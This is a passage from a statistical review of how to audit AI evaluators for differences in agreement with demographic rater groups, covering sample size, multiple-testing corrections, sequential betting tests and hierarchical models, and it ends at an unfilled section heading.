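The effect was larger for a dataset of toxic comments, where the same few people rated each batch of 20. When the analysis ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference in majority-vote accuracy, but accounting for the batches raised the number to 2,500. With a smaller difference between the models, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough on the DICES data when the researchers didn't track who gave each rating. When they did, the difference in accuracy never reached significance, even with 50,000 ratings.

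These results agree with the effective-sample-size formula, in which repeated judgments from one person add less information than judgments from several people. The simulated models' answers are also resampled ratings from real people, so the comparison resembles one between panels of raters. But Pandita and colleagues did not divide the raters by demographic group, which they leave to future work.

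### Evidence for more items instead

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommended the opposite, which is to collect one rating per item and spend the rest of the budget on more items. They studied machine translation, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to sentences or short passages. Three translators had rated every document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

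For each pair of simulated studies, Riley and colleagues checked whether every significant difference between translation systems in one study had the same direction in the other. Studies with one rating for each of $n$ documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of $n/2$ documents. They could compare only one rating per document with two, and the raters were trained experts, so they caution that the result may not hold for other people and tasks.

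Much of the disagreement comes from the measure. Riley and colleagues compared average scores. For an average difference, a fixed budget of $B=NK$ ratings per model or group gives a variance of

$$\frac{\omega^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{NK}=\frac{K\omega^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{B},$$

provided that the ratings are independent. The variance grows with $K$, so one rating per item is best. The size of the difference that the researcher is trying to detect stays the same.

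When evaluators are scored by their distance from the average human rating, the measured difference between them depends on the number of ratings per item. Suppose evaluator A always gives the group's true average, evaluator B is always 0.10 too high, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. With one rating per item, the average distance is 0.199 for A and 0.215 for B, so B looks only 0.016 worse. With 25 ratings per item, the human average is less noisy, the distances are 0.040 and 0.101, and B looks 0.061 worse. For a budget of 2,500 ratings, the difference is 8.4 standard errors with one rating per item and 11.0 with 25 (own calculations, assuming normally distributed ratings).

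Majority votes can have the reverse problem. In *Forest vs Tree*, each model gives as many answers per item as there are human ratings. If 30% of model B's answers are noise, its most common answer will often be right once it has given enough answers. More answers per item therefore shrink the difference in accuracy between the worse model and the better one.

An auditor therefore needs to choose the measure before dividing the budget. If she wants to know how often the evaluator agrees with individual members of each group, one rating per item from each group is enough, provided that many different people supply the ratings. If she wants to compare the evaluator with each group's average or range of opinion, she needs several ratings per item from every group. Otherwise, the small samples will create false gaps.

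### Why comparing groups takes more raters than comparing models

None of these studies gives a number of raters that an auditor can simply adopt, partly because they mostly vary the number of ratings per item, $K$. The first term in the variance of an agreement gap depends instead on the number of raters, $R$, which can differ widely for the same $K$. For example, five ratings for each of 1,000 comments could come from five people or from 5,000.

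Studies that compare models can also have the same person rate each one. If she rates two translation systems, her strictness affects both scores and largely disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Riley and colleagues found that giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability of English-German studies, compared with assigning translations freely. An audit that compares raters under 40 with raters over 40 cannot use this method, because each rater belongs to only one group.

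Losing this cancellation can greatly increase the variance of a comparison. Suppose two evaluators' rates of agreement with individual raters have a correlation of 0.8, because some people are hard for any evaluator to match. Sampling raters then adds only a fifth as much variance to a comparison of those evaluators as to a comparison of two groups of the same size (own calculation). A panel large enough to choose between two evaluators may therefore be far too small to show whether either one favours a group.

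Some advice for comparing models can damage an audit. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average and spread. This removes differences in strictness, which are a nuisance when ranking translation systems. In an audit, it would also erase any difference in average ratings between groups, which may partly explain why an evaluator agrees more with one group.

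Their recommendation to divide the work equally among raters carries over to group audits, where unequal workloads waste raters. Their evidence for it was mixed, since equal workloads gave more stable results for English-German but less stable ones for English-Chinese. If one of 11 people supplies half of a group's judgments and the other ten split the rest evenly, the error from sampling people is as large as with 3.6 equally busy raters (own calculation). Riley and colleagues note that many crowdsourcing platforms set no limit on each person's share by default, so an auditor should set one or average the results by rater.

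### Planning an audit by simulation

The variance formula assumes equal groups, a complete crossed design and a simple average. When a planned audit has missing ratings, unequal workloads or a measure such as kappa, the auditor can estimate its power by simulation. Card and colleagues describe a general method of generating many datasets that contain a known effect, applying the planned test to each and counting how often it detects the effect. The version for an agreement gap has seven steps.

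1. Choose the measure, the significance test and the smallest gap that would matter. The test comes first because it determines what the simulated data must contain. The gap should come from a judgment about what would be harmful, since a small pilot's observed gap is mostly noise.

2. Run a pilot in which people from both groups judge the same items. For example, 20 raters per group could judge 40 items each. Keep an identifier for each person, because without it nobody can separate rater variance from the residual.

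3. Estimate the variance components. The spread of the raters' average scores includes some residual noise, which the auditor subtracts. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.118 within groups and the residual standard deviation is 0.40, the rater variance is $0.118^2-0.16/40\approx 0.01$, for a standard deviation of 0.10. The group-by-item variance comes from how much the gap varies across items. If that standard deviation is 0.19, the estimate is $(0.19^2-2\times 0.16/20)/2\approx 0.01$. A mixed model can estimate all the components together when the data are less tidy.

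4. Generate an imitation audit with a chosen number of raters and items. The auditor draws new raters and new items with the estimated spreads, adds the gap from step 1 and generates a match or mismatch for each judgment. Alternatively, she can resample the pilot, as Pandita and colleagues did with DICES. She then has to draw whole people with all their ratings, and pool the two groups first so that the pilot's chance gap doesn't carry over. Resampling 40 people many times cannot show how much variety a larger group would contain.

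5. Run the planned test on the imitation audit and repeat from step 4. The share of repetitions that produce a significant gap in the right direction is the estimated power. With 200 repetitions, which Card and colleagues used for each setting, an estimate of 80% is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 repetitions the uncertainty falls to 2.5 points (own calculations).

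6. Set the true gap to zero and run everything again. About 5% of the results should be significant in either direction. A much higher share means that the test is wrong for the design, usually because it treats one person's ratings as independent.

7. Try other combinations of raters, items and judgments per rater, and find the cheapest one that reaches 80% power. The cost should include the pilot, which in this example uses 1,600 judgments. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) follows this rule when it compares ways of spending an annotation budget, and charges pilot labels to each method that needs them.

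The auditor should also repeat the simulation with larger and smaller variance components, because a pilot gives only a rough estimate of rater variance. If a pilot with 20 raters per group puts the rater standard deviation at 0.10, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.14. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 350 items would then take about 80 raters per group at the best estimate, 44 at the lower end and 150 at the upper end (own calculations, assuming that the raters' average scores are normally distributed). Adding raters to the pilot would narrow that range, but adding items would have little effect.

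## Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests ten groups for an agreement gap, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of declaring at least one gap when none exists. The probability of no false findings in ten independent tests is $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. She can reduce the risk by requiring stronger evidence for each gap, but then she needs more data to detect real gaps.

### How the tests add up

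To compare ten groups with one another, the auditor must test $10\times 9/2=45$ pairs. With 5% tests and no true gaps, she has about a 63% chance of at least one false finding (own calculation, for ten separate groups of equal size). The chance would be 90% if the 45 tests were independent, but each group appears in nine comparisons, so false findings tend to occur together.

Intersections add many more groups. Five racial groups, two genders and four age bands make 89 groups, counting those defined by one, two or all three traits. The 78 groups in *KAISEN*, the audit of health-risk models, form 3,003 possible pairs.

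Auditors also vary things other than the groups. Ten groups, three evaluators, two prompts, two measures and two datasets make 240 tests, and about 12 of them will be significant by chance if there are no gaps (own calculations). An auditor who tries both prompts and publishes results only for the one with the larger gap has still run both sets of tests.

### Three corrections applied to one list

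Suppose an auditor compares each of ten groups with all other raters and sorts the P values from smallest to largest. The last three columns give the thresholds for three common corrections (invented P values, own calculations):

| Rank | P value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
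| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, she would declare six gaps.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005, and she declares one gap. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding among the tests, at 5%. (The 99% intervals in the ten-group DICES audit correspond to a family-wise rate of up to 10%.)

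Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) improved on this by relaxing the threshold after each significant result. The auditor compares the smallest P value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and stops at the first one above its threshold. She declares two gaps, because the second P value, 0.0052, is below 0.0056 but the third, 0.016, is above 0.0063. Like Bonferroni's procedure, Holm's controls the family-wise error rate at 5% however the tests are correlated. It never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni's, so it is the better choice for tests, although it doesn't give narrower confidence intervals.

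Holm's method adds the most power over Bonferroni's when several groups have obvious gaps. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni and 57% with Holm.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared, with the share counted as zero when no findings are declared. The auditor starts from the largest P value and works up the table until she finds one at or below its threshold, which is the rank times 0.05/10. Here that is 0.019, at rank 4. She declares four gaps, one for that group and one for each of the three groups with smaller P values. These include the group at rank 3, even though its P value of 0.016 is above its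 own threshold.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many audits, so it doesn't mean that 5% of these four findings are false. If no group has a gap, every finding is false and the two error rates are equal. The more real gaps there are, the more lenient the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure becomes relative to the others.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The trial's published P values were uncorrected, and nine were below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction left three significant differences, none of them in mortality. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure added a fourth, the lower death rate with the new treatment (P = 0.0095).

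### Permutation tests on the largest gap

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections allow for the worst case, so they are too strict when the tests are closely related. Suppose an auditor measures the same gap between two groups with ten wordings of the evaluator's prompt. If the results correlate at 0.9, the ten tests provide little more information than one would.

A permutation test like the one in the DICES audit can take this into account. After each shuffle, the auditor recalculates all ten gaps in standard errors and records only the largest. After thousands of shuffles, she finds the value that the largest gap exceeded in 5% of them, and calls any gap in the original data above that value statistically significant. This controls the family-wise error rate. The shuffled gaps are as correlated as the original ones, so the threshold in this example is only about 2.4 standard errors, compared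 with 2.8 for Bonferroni (own calculation).

Statisticians call this the Westfall-Young method and usually describe it in terms of the smallest P value. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proved that when there are very many tests, no other method that applies a single threshold to all of them can have more power at the same family-wise error rate. The proof assumes that real effects are rare and that each test is correlated with only a limited number of others.

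The guarantee is weaker when the tests compare ten groups. Shuffling all the labels mixes the members of any group that truly differs into the other nine, so the threshold is exact only if no group differs.

Shuffling can also mislead when groups differ in spread. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues point out that a permutation test's null hypothesis is that two groups are alike in every respect, while auditors usually want to know only whether their averages differ (*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, 2020). Suppose 20 raters from one group vary twice as much in their agreement with the evaluator as 200 raters from another. If the averages are equal, a permutation test on the raw gap would wrongly show a difference about 25% of the time (own calculation). DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by dividing the gap by its standard error, recalculated for every shuffle, which makes the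 test valid in large samples.

### What correction costs

A stricter threshold raises the minimum detectable gap, and more data can bring it back down. For 80% power in each test, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{z_{\text{corrected}}+0.84}{1.96+0.84}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to the audit that needed 1,090 items per group to tell 80% agreement from 75%. The last column gives the power of each test if the auditor corrects but collects no more data (own calculations, with Bonferroni):

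| Tests | Threshold in standard errors | Sample multiplier | Items per group | Power with 1,090 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 1,090 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.39 | 1.3 | 1,450 | 66% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 | 1,850 | 50% |
| 45 | 3.26 | 2.1 | 2,340 | 32% |
| 240 | 3.71 | 2.6 | 2,880 | 18% |

The same multipliers apply to the number of raters. Detecting a gap of 0.05 in the DICES correlations requires 72 raters per group for one test, about 122 for ten tests, and about 154 for 45.

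Each additional test increases the required sample by less than the one before, so going from 10 tests to 240 raises it by only about half. But few auditors can recruit even 1.7 times as many people from their smallest group. If they correct for multiple tests without a larger sample, they will miss many real gaps.

### The dispute over correcting

Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple tests. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 articles on the question. Five oppose correction, two support it generally, and eleven say it depends on the case.

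One argument against correcting for multiple tests is that each test addresses a separate question. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is right for a joint hypothesis, such as "the evaluator treats all ten groups alike", because a false positive for any one group is enough to wrongly reject it. According to the paper, a claim about Latinx women alone needs no correction, because testing nine other groups doesn't change that test's error rate.

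Hoffmann and colleagues object that researchers could use this argument to avoid correcting almost anything. A drug company could test three doses, find that only the third works, call the tests three separate questions and market the third dose. They propose that researchers correct if and only if they emphasize some results because of their small P values. An auditor who tests ten groups and puts the one significant gap in her abstract has to correct for ten tests. She can skip the correction if she gives all ten results equal weight, but then she can't declare that any particular group has a gap.

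That rule suits published audits, since the groups with significant results usually become the main finding. However, it leaves open which error rate to control and how strictly. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that this depends on how much harm each kind of error does. They consider Bonferroni justified only when real effects are very unlikely and false findings do far more harm than missed ones to everyone affected. They also reject relying on informal judgment instead of a formal correction, which they say is the advice of Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*. They write that nobody can judge intuitively how many findings in a large search are due to chance.

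Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on how bad a false finding is compared with a missed gap. Suppose two of ten groups have real gaps, and an uncorrected test has 80% power to detect each one. Without correction, the auditor finds 1.6 real gaps on average and declares 0.4 false ones. With a Bonferroni correction, she finds 1.0 real gaps and 0.04 false ones. Correcting therefore makes her miss 0.60 more real gaps per audit but declare 0.36 fewer false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false finding is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed gap (own calculation).

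A team checking its own evaluator before release should probably accept more false alarms, because a false alarm may require a week of extra ratings, while a missed gap may affect users for years. A regulator or journalist who publicly accuses a company of bias against a named group should control the family-wise error rate, because one false accusation does lasting damage. An auditor can also use both approaches, first searching with a lenient threshold and then collecting new ratings to test only the flagged groups.

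An audit that clears an evaluator only if it passes a test in every group needs no correction for multiple testing to guard against false clearance.

### Asking fewer questions

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. Comparing each of ten groups with everyone else takes ten tests, while comparing every pair takes 45. An auditor can also name a few primary comparisons before she sees any data, as researchers do with the main outcomes of clinical trials. With three primary comparisons, she needs 1.3 times the sample required for a single test. She can still report estimates and confidence intervals for the other groups, but a small P value among them is only a reason to run another study.

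An auditor's primary comparisons should be the ones where a gap would do the most harm and the data could detect it. If she chooses them after looking at the results, her correction for multiple testing has to include every comparison she looked at.

Alternatively, she can run one overall test of whether agreement varies across the groups at all. For separate groups with independent estimates, she calculates

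$$Q=\sum_g\frac{(a_g-\bar{a})^2}{\text{SE}_g^2},$$

where $a_g$ is the evaluator's agreement with group $g$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all groups, weighted by precision. With ten groups, $Q$ exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time if there are no gaps.

The overall test is good at detecting many small gaps. If five groups lie 1.25 standard errors above the average and five lie 1.25 below it, the overall test has 80% power, while ten Bonferroni-corrected tests would find at least one of these gaps only about half the time. But if only one group differs, the overall test needs about 18% more data than the corrected tests to reach the same power (own calculations).

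A significant overall test doesn't identify which groups differ. Following it with ten uncorrected tests controls the family-wise error rate only if no group differs. If one group does differ, the overall test will tend to be significant, and the other nine are then tested without correction. Greenland and Hofman prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the groups together using partial pooling.

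### Searching through many subgroups

Auditors don't always know in advance which groups to check. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents methods for searching large collections of overlapping groups. It distinguishes between certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and flagging a group for which it performs poorly.

To certify that a model performs adequately for a group, an auditor can control the family-wise error rate. She resamples the audit data many times, keeping each person's traits attached to their record, and measures how far each group's result moves from its original estimate. She scales these movements for group size and uses the largest in each resample to set margins wide enough for all the confidence bounds to hold at once. The bound for any group in the collection is then valid, even if she picked the group because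 it looked bad.

The scaling gives small groups wider margins of their own. Without it, the results of very small groups would vary so much that they would widen the margins for every group and make the method unworkable. The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds designed to all hold at once in 90% of audits did so in 81% to 85% when there were 400 observations or fewer.

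Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate when they flag groups that a model treats badly, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure controls this rate for independent tests, but tests on overlapping groups, such as women and women under 25, are not independent. Cherian and Candès prove that it still controls the rate in large samples if each outcome is a match or a mismatch and the auditor compares the groups with a known standard.

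They applied it to COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. Earlier work had concentrated on race, but they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants they traced the high false-positive rates to the younger ones.

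Testing many groups at once requires a lot of data in each group. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates an audit with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 per group. With a false discovery rate of 5%, a single bad group would have to exceed the tolerated level by about 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.4 if the auditor tested only that group (own calculation).

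Traits such as age raise a further problem, because the auditor can split people at any age and choose the split with the largest gap. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) covers all the splits with one test. For an essay scorer, the auditor would sort the essays by the writers' ages and keep a running total of each scoring error minus the average error. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model underrates older writers, the total moves far from zero. The test compares the largest distance from zero with what chance would produce. It accounts for the choice of split but not for the choice of trait, so an auditor who repeats it for education and first language still has to correct for three tests.

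When an auditor has no fixed list of groups to test, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data. She uses one part to find suspicious groups and the other to test them. Only the groups she tests on the second part count towards the correction, but each test has less data.

### Checking the data as they arrive

Evaluators change after release, so auditors may want to check them continuously. Repeating an ordinary test whenever new data arrive creates another multiple-testing problem. Testing at the 5% level after each fifth of the data gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing after each tenth gives 19% (own calculations). An auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually declare a gap even if none exists.

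An auditor who checks results on a fixed schedule can require very strong evidence at early checks and relax the threshold later. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test seven LLMs on hiring, loan and university-admission decisions. Another LLM proposed traits that might sway the decisions, and the researchers compared paired versions of each application that differed in one trait. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of traits, and stopping early saved about a third of the cost. They found hiring effects of 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly in favor of women and of applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

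Arcuschin and colleagues applied the correction separately to each combination of LLM and task. If no biases existed, the chance of at least one false finding across the 21 combinations could be as high as 66% (own calculation). They also report that only 67% of the biases they detected have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is odd, because nearly all results that pass a threshold stricter than 5% should have such intervals. A possible explanation is that the intervals ignored the pairing of the applications, which would make them too wide.

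Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, remove the need for a schedule. The auditor starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets that the evaluator favours one group. At each step she receives one result from each group, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, and her wealth $W$ changes to

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\left[1+\lambda_t(Y_0-Y_1)\right].$$

The auditor chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ using only earlier results. A negative stake is a bet on the other group. If there is no gap, the bets are fair and her wealth stays at 1 dollar on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1/20, so she can check her wealth after every result and declare a gap if it reaches 20 dollars, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

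For agreement rates of 80% and 75%, the best stake is 14% of her wealth, and she would need about 840 pairs of results on average to reach 20 dollars. In practice she has to learn the stake from the data, which takes longer (own calculation). In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that betting usually detected gaps sooner than repeated permutation tests with a valid correction. Uncorrected permutation tests were occasionally faster but had very high false-alarm rates.

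For ten groups, Chugg and colleagues run nine bets at once, comparing group 1 with group 2, group 2 with group 3, and so on, and raise the target to 9 × 20 = 180 dollars. With the same stakes, reaching 180 dollars takes about 1.7 times as long as reaching 20. This design can be slow when a large gap is spread over many small steps. If agreement rises by one percentage point from each group to the next, the first and last groups differ by nine points, but each bet tests a gap of only one point. Betting on all 45 pairs would raise the target to 900 dollars, but the auditor would probably find the gap much sooner (own calculations).

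*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) combines the evidence from all groups into one overall test. Multiplying the wealth from separate bets detects gaps quickly when many groups have them, because small gains compound. Averaging the wealth is safer when only a few groups have gaps, because losses on the other groups can't wipe out the gains. The paper's test balances the two approaches. Like any overall test, it doesn't show which groups are affected.

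All these betting tests assume that new results come from new people, or at least that earlier results don't predict the next gap. If the same few raters keep supplying labels, the auditor will eventually detect a gap between the two panels, even if the populations they were drawn from don't differ.

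## Hierarchical models for small and overlapping groups

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, estimates agreement for all groups in one analysis and moves uncertain estimates for small groups towards those of the other groups. It usually gives more accurate estimates and fewer false findings than analysing each group separately. But it can hide a real gap in a small group, because it adjusts the estimates most for groups with the least data.

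### A model of agreement

Suppose an evaluator and a panel of raters score comments for offensiveness, and $y_{ri}$ measures how close the evaluator's score for item $i$ is to rater $r$'s score. For a rater from group $g$, the auditor can write

$$y_{ri}=\mu+\beta_g+u_r+v_i+w_{gi}+e_{ri}.$$

Average agreement is $\mu$, and $\beta_g$ is how far group $g$ lies above or below it. The rater term $u_r$, the group-by-item term $w_{gi}$ and the residual $e_{ri}$ are the sources of variation in the earlier formula for the variance of a gap. The new item term $v_i$ is positive for easy items. The auditor assumes that these four terms vary around zero and estimates from the data how widely each varies.

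The difference between two groups' coefficients, $\beta_A-\beta_B$, answers the audit question. The other terms are there mainly to get its standard error right.

If the evaluator and the raters give yes-or-no labels, the auditor models the probability $p_{ri}$ that the two labels match:

$$\log\frac{p_{ri}}{1-p_{ri}}=\mu+\beta_g+u_r+v_i+w_{gi}.$$

The left side is the log odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The equation has no separate residual because a match that occurs with probability $p$ already has variance $p(1-p)$.

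Coefficients in log odds are easy to misread because $\beta_A-\beta_B$ compares the groups on an item of typical difficulty, rather than averaged over all items. Overall agreement rates of 80% and 75% differ by 0.29 in log odds, but if item terms have a standard deviation of 1.5, the value of $\beta_A-\beta_B$ that produces those rates is about 0.38 (own calculation). The auditor should convert the model's results into percentages, averaged over raters and items, before reporting a gap.

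Leaving out the rater term is usually the worst mistake. In the earlier example with 11 raters per group and 350 items, it led to a false finding about 65% of the time.

The item term matters most when groups judge different items. Suppose one group judges 50 comments, the other judges another 50, and item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.20 on the agreement scale. Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets then add a standard error of 0.04 to the gap, and an auditor who omits the item term will miss nearly all of it. If both groups judge the same items, difficulty cancels out and omitting the term has little effect.

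The group-by-item term matters when there are many raters but few items. With 500 raters per group, ten shared items, and the standard deviations from the earlier rater example, the true standard error is 0.046. A model without the group-by-item term would estimate it at about 0.01 (own calculations).

### Partial pooling

The auditor could estimate each group's coefficient from that group's data alone, or she could assume that all groups are the same. Partial pooling is a compromise. She assumes that the true group coefficients are themselves spread around the average with some standard deviation $\tau$. If a group's observed gap from the average is $d$, with standard error $s$, the pooled estimate is

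$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\times d.$$

Suppose the observed gap is 0.10, its standard error is 0.06, and groups typically differ from the average by 0.03. The multiplier is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.2, so the estimated gap shrinks to 0.02. The shrinkage is this large because a true gap of 0.10 would be more than three times the typical size, while a sampling error of 0.06 or more is common. Most groups with an observed gap of 0.10 would therefore have a much smaller true gap.

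The same observed gap shrinks less when the group has more data (own calculations, with $\tau$ = 0.03):

| Standard error | Pooled estimate of a 0.10 gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 0.12 | 0.006 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) fit a hierarchical model to data from a trial of services for premature infants at eight sites. When they cut one site's sample from 138 children to 30, its estimate moved much closer to the average.

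### Groups defined by several traits

Five racial groups, two genders and four age bands make 40 combinations, many of which will contain only a handful of raters. The auditor could pool all 40 towards the overall average, but she would be ignoring what the data show about each trait. Gelman and colleagues advise against treating such combinations as interchangeable. She can instead give each trait its own coefficient and add a term $c$ for the combination:

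$$\beta_g=\beta_{\text{race}}+\beta_{\text{gender}}+\beta_{\text{age}}+c_{\text{race, gender, age}}.$$

The model then pools only $c$, the combination's departure from the sum of its traits.

Suppose the evaluator agrees with 78% of all judgments, and that its agreement is 2 percentage points lower for Black raters, 1 point lower for women and 3 points lower for people over 60. Adding these differences to the overall rate gives a prediction of 72% for Black women over 60. Five such women judge 20 items each, and the evaluator matches 62% of their labels, with a standard error of about 6 points. If a group's true agreement typically differs from its prediction by 3 points, the model shrinks the observed shortfall from 10 points to 2, which gives an estimate of 70%. Pooling towards the overall average would have given 75% (own calculations, treating the trait coefficients as known).

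If the audit had included no Black women over 60, the model would still have estimated 72% for them, using only data from other people.

Whether an evaluator treats a group worse than its separate traits predict can depend on the scale. Suppose the evaluator agrees with 90% of White men's judgments and with 80% of both White women's and Black men's. Adding the differences in percentage points predicts 70% agreement for Black women, while adding them in log odds predicts 64%. An actual rate of 67% would be lower than the first prediction but higher than the second (own calculation). An auditor who reports an "intersectional effect" should therefore state the scale.

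### A study of intersecting traits in safety ratings

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied hierarchical models to ratings from 252 raters in the United States and India. They judged 1,340 chatbot conversations, including the 350 from the DICES audit, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. The researchers combined each rater's answers to 16 to 24 questions about a conversation into one rating of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe", which gave 101,286 ratings in total.

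They modelled these ratings rather than agreement with an AI evaluator, so their results cannot show whether an evaluator agrees more with some groups than with others.

The simplest models contained only rater and conversation terms. The next ones added race, gender, age and education separately, and the "intersectional" ones let the effect of race depend on the other traits. Homan and colleagues fitted one series to all the data and another to the 656 conversations that experts had graded for severity. Some models in the second series also let each rater respond differently to severity. The researchers mention seven models, but their results table lists eight.

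They chose between models mainly by how well each should predict new ratings, using three measures that approximate testing on data left out of the fit. On the main one, higher scores are better:

| Model | All data | Conversations with severity grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation only | −56,412 | −35,303 |
| Traits added separately | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| The same, with individual responses to severity | | −26,514 |
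| Race interacting with other traits | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| The same, with individual responses to severity | | −26,510 |

The intersectional models scored best in both series, but by only 25 and 4 points over the closest rival, and the paper gives no standard errors for those differences. The much larger improvement over the simplest models is probably an artifact of missing data. Adding race to a model that already has a separate term for every rater improves it little. However, 44 raters did not report their race, and standard software drops such raters from any model that includes it. The score is a total over ratings, so a model fitted to fewer ratings gets a higher score.

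Homan and colleagues report that race and gender had no clear effects by themselves but strong effects in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters called conversations unsafe more often. Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by 11 points.

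The evidence for combinations of traits is weaker than this suggests. In the all-data model, 35 coefficients combine race with gender, age or education, and only one, for East Asian women, has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Chance alone would produce one or two such intervals (own count and calculation). The interval for South Asian women includes zero.

Homan and colleagues also call it "striking" that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times more likely than White raters to report unsafe content. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. They put the probability of a large effect at 88%. The same calculation gives about 39% for combinations that apparently had no raters, such as multiracial people with "other" education. The 39% comes entirely from the prior, the assumptions about plausible values that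 a Bayesian analyst makes before seeing the data.

None of the models includes an interaction between race and conversation, although the paper opens with a conversation about a "lynching tree" that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called unsafe. With so many conversations, the omission should matter little for the average effect of race, but the models leave out the kind of disagreement that motivated the study.

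### Frameworks for evaluating AI systems

Auditors could adapt hierarchical models that researchers have recently built for testing AI systems. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for Bayesian models in which questions belong to benchmarks and benchmarks belong to broader domains. The software is designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results. In one example, the paper compares two language models on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. The hierarchical model and ordinary *t*-tests identified the same two differences, as one would expect with that much data.

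A better test is to vary the amount of data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an AI agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. NIST, the US standards agency, found that well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently. Mixed models also require more assumptions, and an analyst can check only some of them.

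*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) groups prompts with similar meanings so that near-duplicates don't count as independent items. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fairness audit. It models each score as depending on whether a human or an LLM judge gave it and on features of the item, such as its length. An auditor could add the human raters' group to this model and test whether the difference between LLM and human scores varies by group.

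*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) models agreement between an AI and human readers and checks whether the results hold under several defensible sets of assumptions. That check would be useful in any audit with small groups.

### Whether pooling replaces a correction for many tests

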